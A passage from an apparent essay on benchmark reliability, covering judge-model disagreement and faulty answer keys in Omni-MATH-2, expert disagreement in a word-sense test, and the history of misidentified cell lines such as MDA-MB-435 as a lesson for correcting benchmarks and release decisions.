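Ballon and colleagues studied this after cleaning Omni-MATH. A mathematician read all the problems twice and edited 647, for example to add missing information. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, tags 247 problems that don't suit automatic marking: 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 should be deleted, with some problems in more than one group. Ballon and colleagues then gave the other 4,181 problems to five models and had both Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own small marking model, and GPT-5 mini mark every answer.

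| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini moved from third place to first. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and set aside 14 that involved dataset errors. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. It usually erred in judging whether two expressions were equal, sometimes when they differed only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

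The 96.4% covers only answers on which the judges disagreed, about 8% of GPT-5's answers, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The audit also doesn't show how often both judges were wrong about the same answer. GPT-5's total is nearly the same under either judge, but that total hides many disagreements that mostly cancel out. The scores imply that GPT-5 mini accepted about 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected and rejected about 150 that Omni-Judge accepted. For Gemini, the disagreements did not cancel out.

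A better judge can't compensate for a bad answer key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, because 85 is divisible by 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini was told to treat the key as correct, so it marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reasons. Of the 100 disagreements, 11 involved wrong or incomplete keys, because the cleaning had covered only the questions.

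Neither judge correctly handled questions that should not have been marked this way. GPT-5 correctly reported that 28 of the 61 image problems lacked the information needed to solve them, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses as incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 as incorrect. On one estimation problem, GPT-5 gave a figure worth 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's rules but got no credit.

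Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges for disputed answers and allowing partial credit and abstentions. Maintainers should also have people check a random sample of the judges' decisions, including unanimous ones. For mathematics, a computer algebra program can often confirm that two answers are equivalent without an AI judge.

### When experts disagree

The lexicographers in the word-sense study were all professionals, but all three chose the same response on only 35.5% of the 363 items. Researchers often express agreement as

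κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three reviewers scored 0.537. These were the most doubtful items, so they would probably agree more often on the rest.

Some disagreements between reviewers can't be resolved. In one item, the words "says Ray White" follow a quotation, and the reviewers split over whether "says" means "express in words", "utter aloud" or "state as one's opinion". The text doesn't show whether White was speaking or writing.

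Lexicographers disagreed on 183 of the labels in the revised test, which were decided by two votes to one. GPT-5.5 leads the third-placed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 0.68 percentage points, or 33 items. Another three lexicographers might have decided enough of those 183 items differently to change the order. Philippov and colleagues also treat the top three models as tied, but their reason is that the gaps are too small for a test of this size.

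One remedy is to merge categories that experts can't reliably tell apart. When Philippov and colleagues grouped similar word senses, unanimous agreement rose from 35.5% to 63.1%, and the leading models' scores on the 307 reviewed items rose from about 66% to 87%. Part of the rise in scores was automatic, because merging can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Random groupings of the same sizes raised scores by 9 to 10 points, about half as much. The grouping came from the company that ran the study, and with three public groupings, scores on the same items were between 78% and 81%. After merging, the test no longer measures the finer distinctions.

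Deciding what to do is harder when a model may be better than its reviewers. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", three leading models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers took it to mean the activity of negotiating. Philippov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in the models, and it may be, but models with better judgement than the lexicographers would produce the same disagreement.

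Agreement between models doesn't establish that a label is correct. On the 307 reviewed items, the models' κ with each other was 0.79, higher than the lexicographers' 0.60 among themselves, but agreement between models and lexicographers was only 0.55. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes and, as with the recomputed medical keys, pass them on to a key they help correct. Models can also influence a key indirectly. The reviewers' screen highlighted senses that the earlier annotation or the automated systems had identified as plausible, and nobody measured whether the highlighting affected the reviewers' choices.

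In mathematics, reviewers can ask for a proof. GPT-5 answered one Omni-MATH problem with a formula that looked nothing like the answer in the key. Two mathematicians, helped by a group of AI models that included GPT-5, confirmed that the answers were equal. GPT-5's involvement would be a conflict of interest if the models had only voted, but people can check a proof no matter who wrote it. They can also check a program by running it or a measurement by repeating it. If a disputed item allows no such check, maintainers can publish every reviewer's choice and report how much the scores would change under each defensible key.

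### Mistakes that are already in use

Copies of a faulty item, and conclusions drawn from it, remain after the item is corrected. Cell biologists have dealt with this problem for half a century. They grow human cells as cell lines, which can keep dividing for decades, and a few stray cells from one line can take over another.

The cell line MDA-MB-435 was thought to come from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. In December 1992 it was added as a breast cancer line to the NCI-60, a panel of cell lines for screening cancer drugs. In 2000 researchers noticed that its gene activity resembled that of melanoma, a skin cancer. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* recounts that variants of the line made proteins typical of pigment cells and lacked several proteins typical of breast cancer. DNA tests later matched the line to M14, a melanoma line from a 33-year-old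 man.

The match didn't show which of the two lines had the wrong label. Some researchers thought that breast cancer cells might have taken on features of melanoma. A 2009 letter pointed out that the cells had two X chromosomes, although M14's donor was male, and suggested that M14 was the misidentified line.

Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435*, settled the question with material from a hospital archive: M14 cells frozen in December 1975, seven weeks before anyone began growing MDA-MB-435, and blood serum taken from the melanoma patient in 1973. Both lines matched the serum. The cells had lost most of the Y chromosome and probably duplicated the X, which explained the earlier confusion.

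People kept using the old label despite the evidence from 2000 onwards. Korch and colleagues found that 123 of 221 papers (56%) published between 2013 and 2016 still described MDA-MB-435 as breast cancer.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines with no known authentic cells, and found 32,755. Other papers had cited these more than 500,000 times. In samples, 6.5% of the papers did not belong on the list, but the search also missed papers that don't name their cells in the title, abstract or keywords. The number of new papers each year was still growing. *Cell line authentication*, a later check of submitted manuscripts, found that 216 of 4,138 human cell lines (5.2%) were misidentified.

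The 32,755 papers are not necessarily wrong. Some experiments would work with almost any human cells, and a result can remain valid once readers know which cells produced it. Horbach and Halffman therefore propose adding a notice of the cell line's true identity to each paper and retracting only those with seriously false conclusions.

One of their cases shows how a wrong label can also create false confirmation. ALVA-31, supposedly a separate prostate cancer line, was really PC-3. One research team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 cells to make sure the effect wasn't specific to one type of cell, but was actually testing the same line twice.

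Derived benchmarks carry the same risk. If two datasets both include a copy of the same faulty GSM8K question, a model's matching results on them don't confirm each other. Horbach and Halffman recommend standard identifiers and a record of each cell line's history. Benchmark builders could keep the original item's identifier in every copy and variant, so that maintainers who correct the original can find everything made from it. Without that identifier, maintainers have to search for matching text, which can miss reworded copies.

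A composite index is easier to correct, because whoever runs it can recalculate every value from the revised scores. But recalculating doesn't update the values that people have already quoted in forecasts or written into policies, so anyone who relies on an old value needs to look up the new one.

Release decisions are the hardest to correct. Suppose a developer released a model because it scored below a threshold, but its corrected score is above the threshold. The developer can re-grade the stored responses and ask whether the other evidence would still have justified the release. It can do this even if the model can't be run again, provided it kept the responses, the version of the test and its reasons for the release. Often the decision will stand, just as many papers that used misidentified cells do. It makes sense to start with decisions that depended on a single test and with models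 that people are still using.

If the decision doesn't stand, new safeguards can't undo any help the model has already given to someone planning an attack. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can only warn those it knows about and apply stricter safeguards to the next model.
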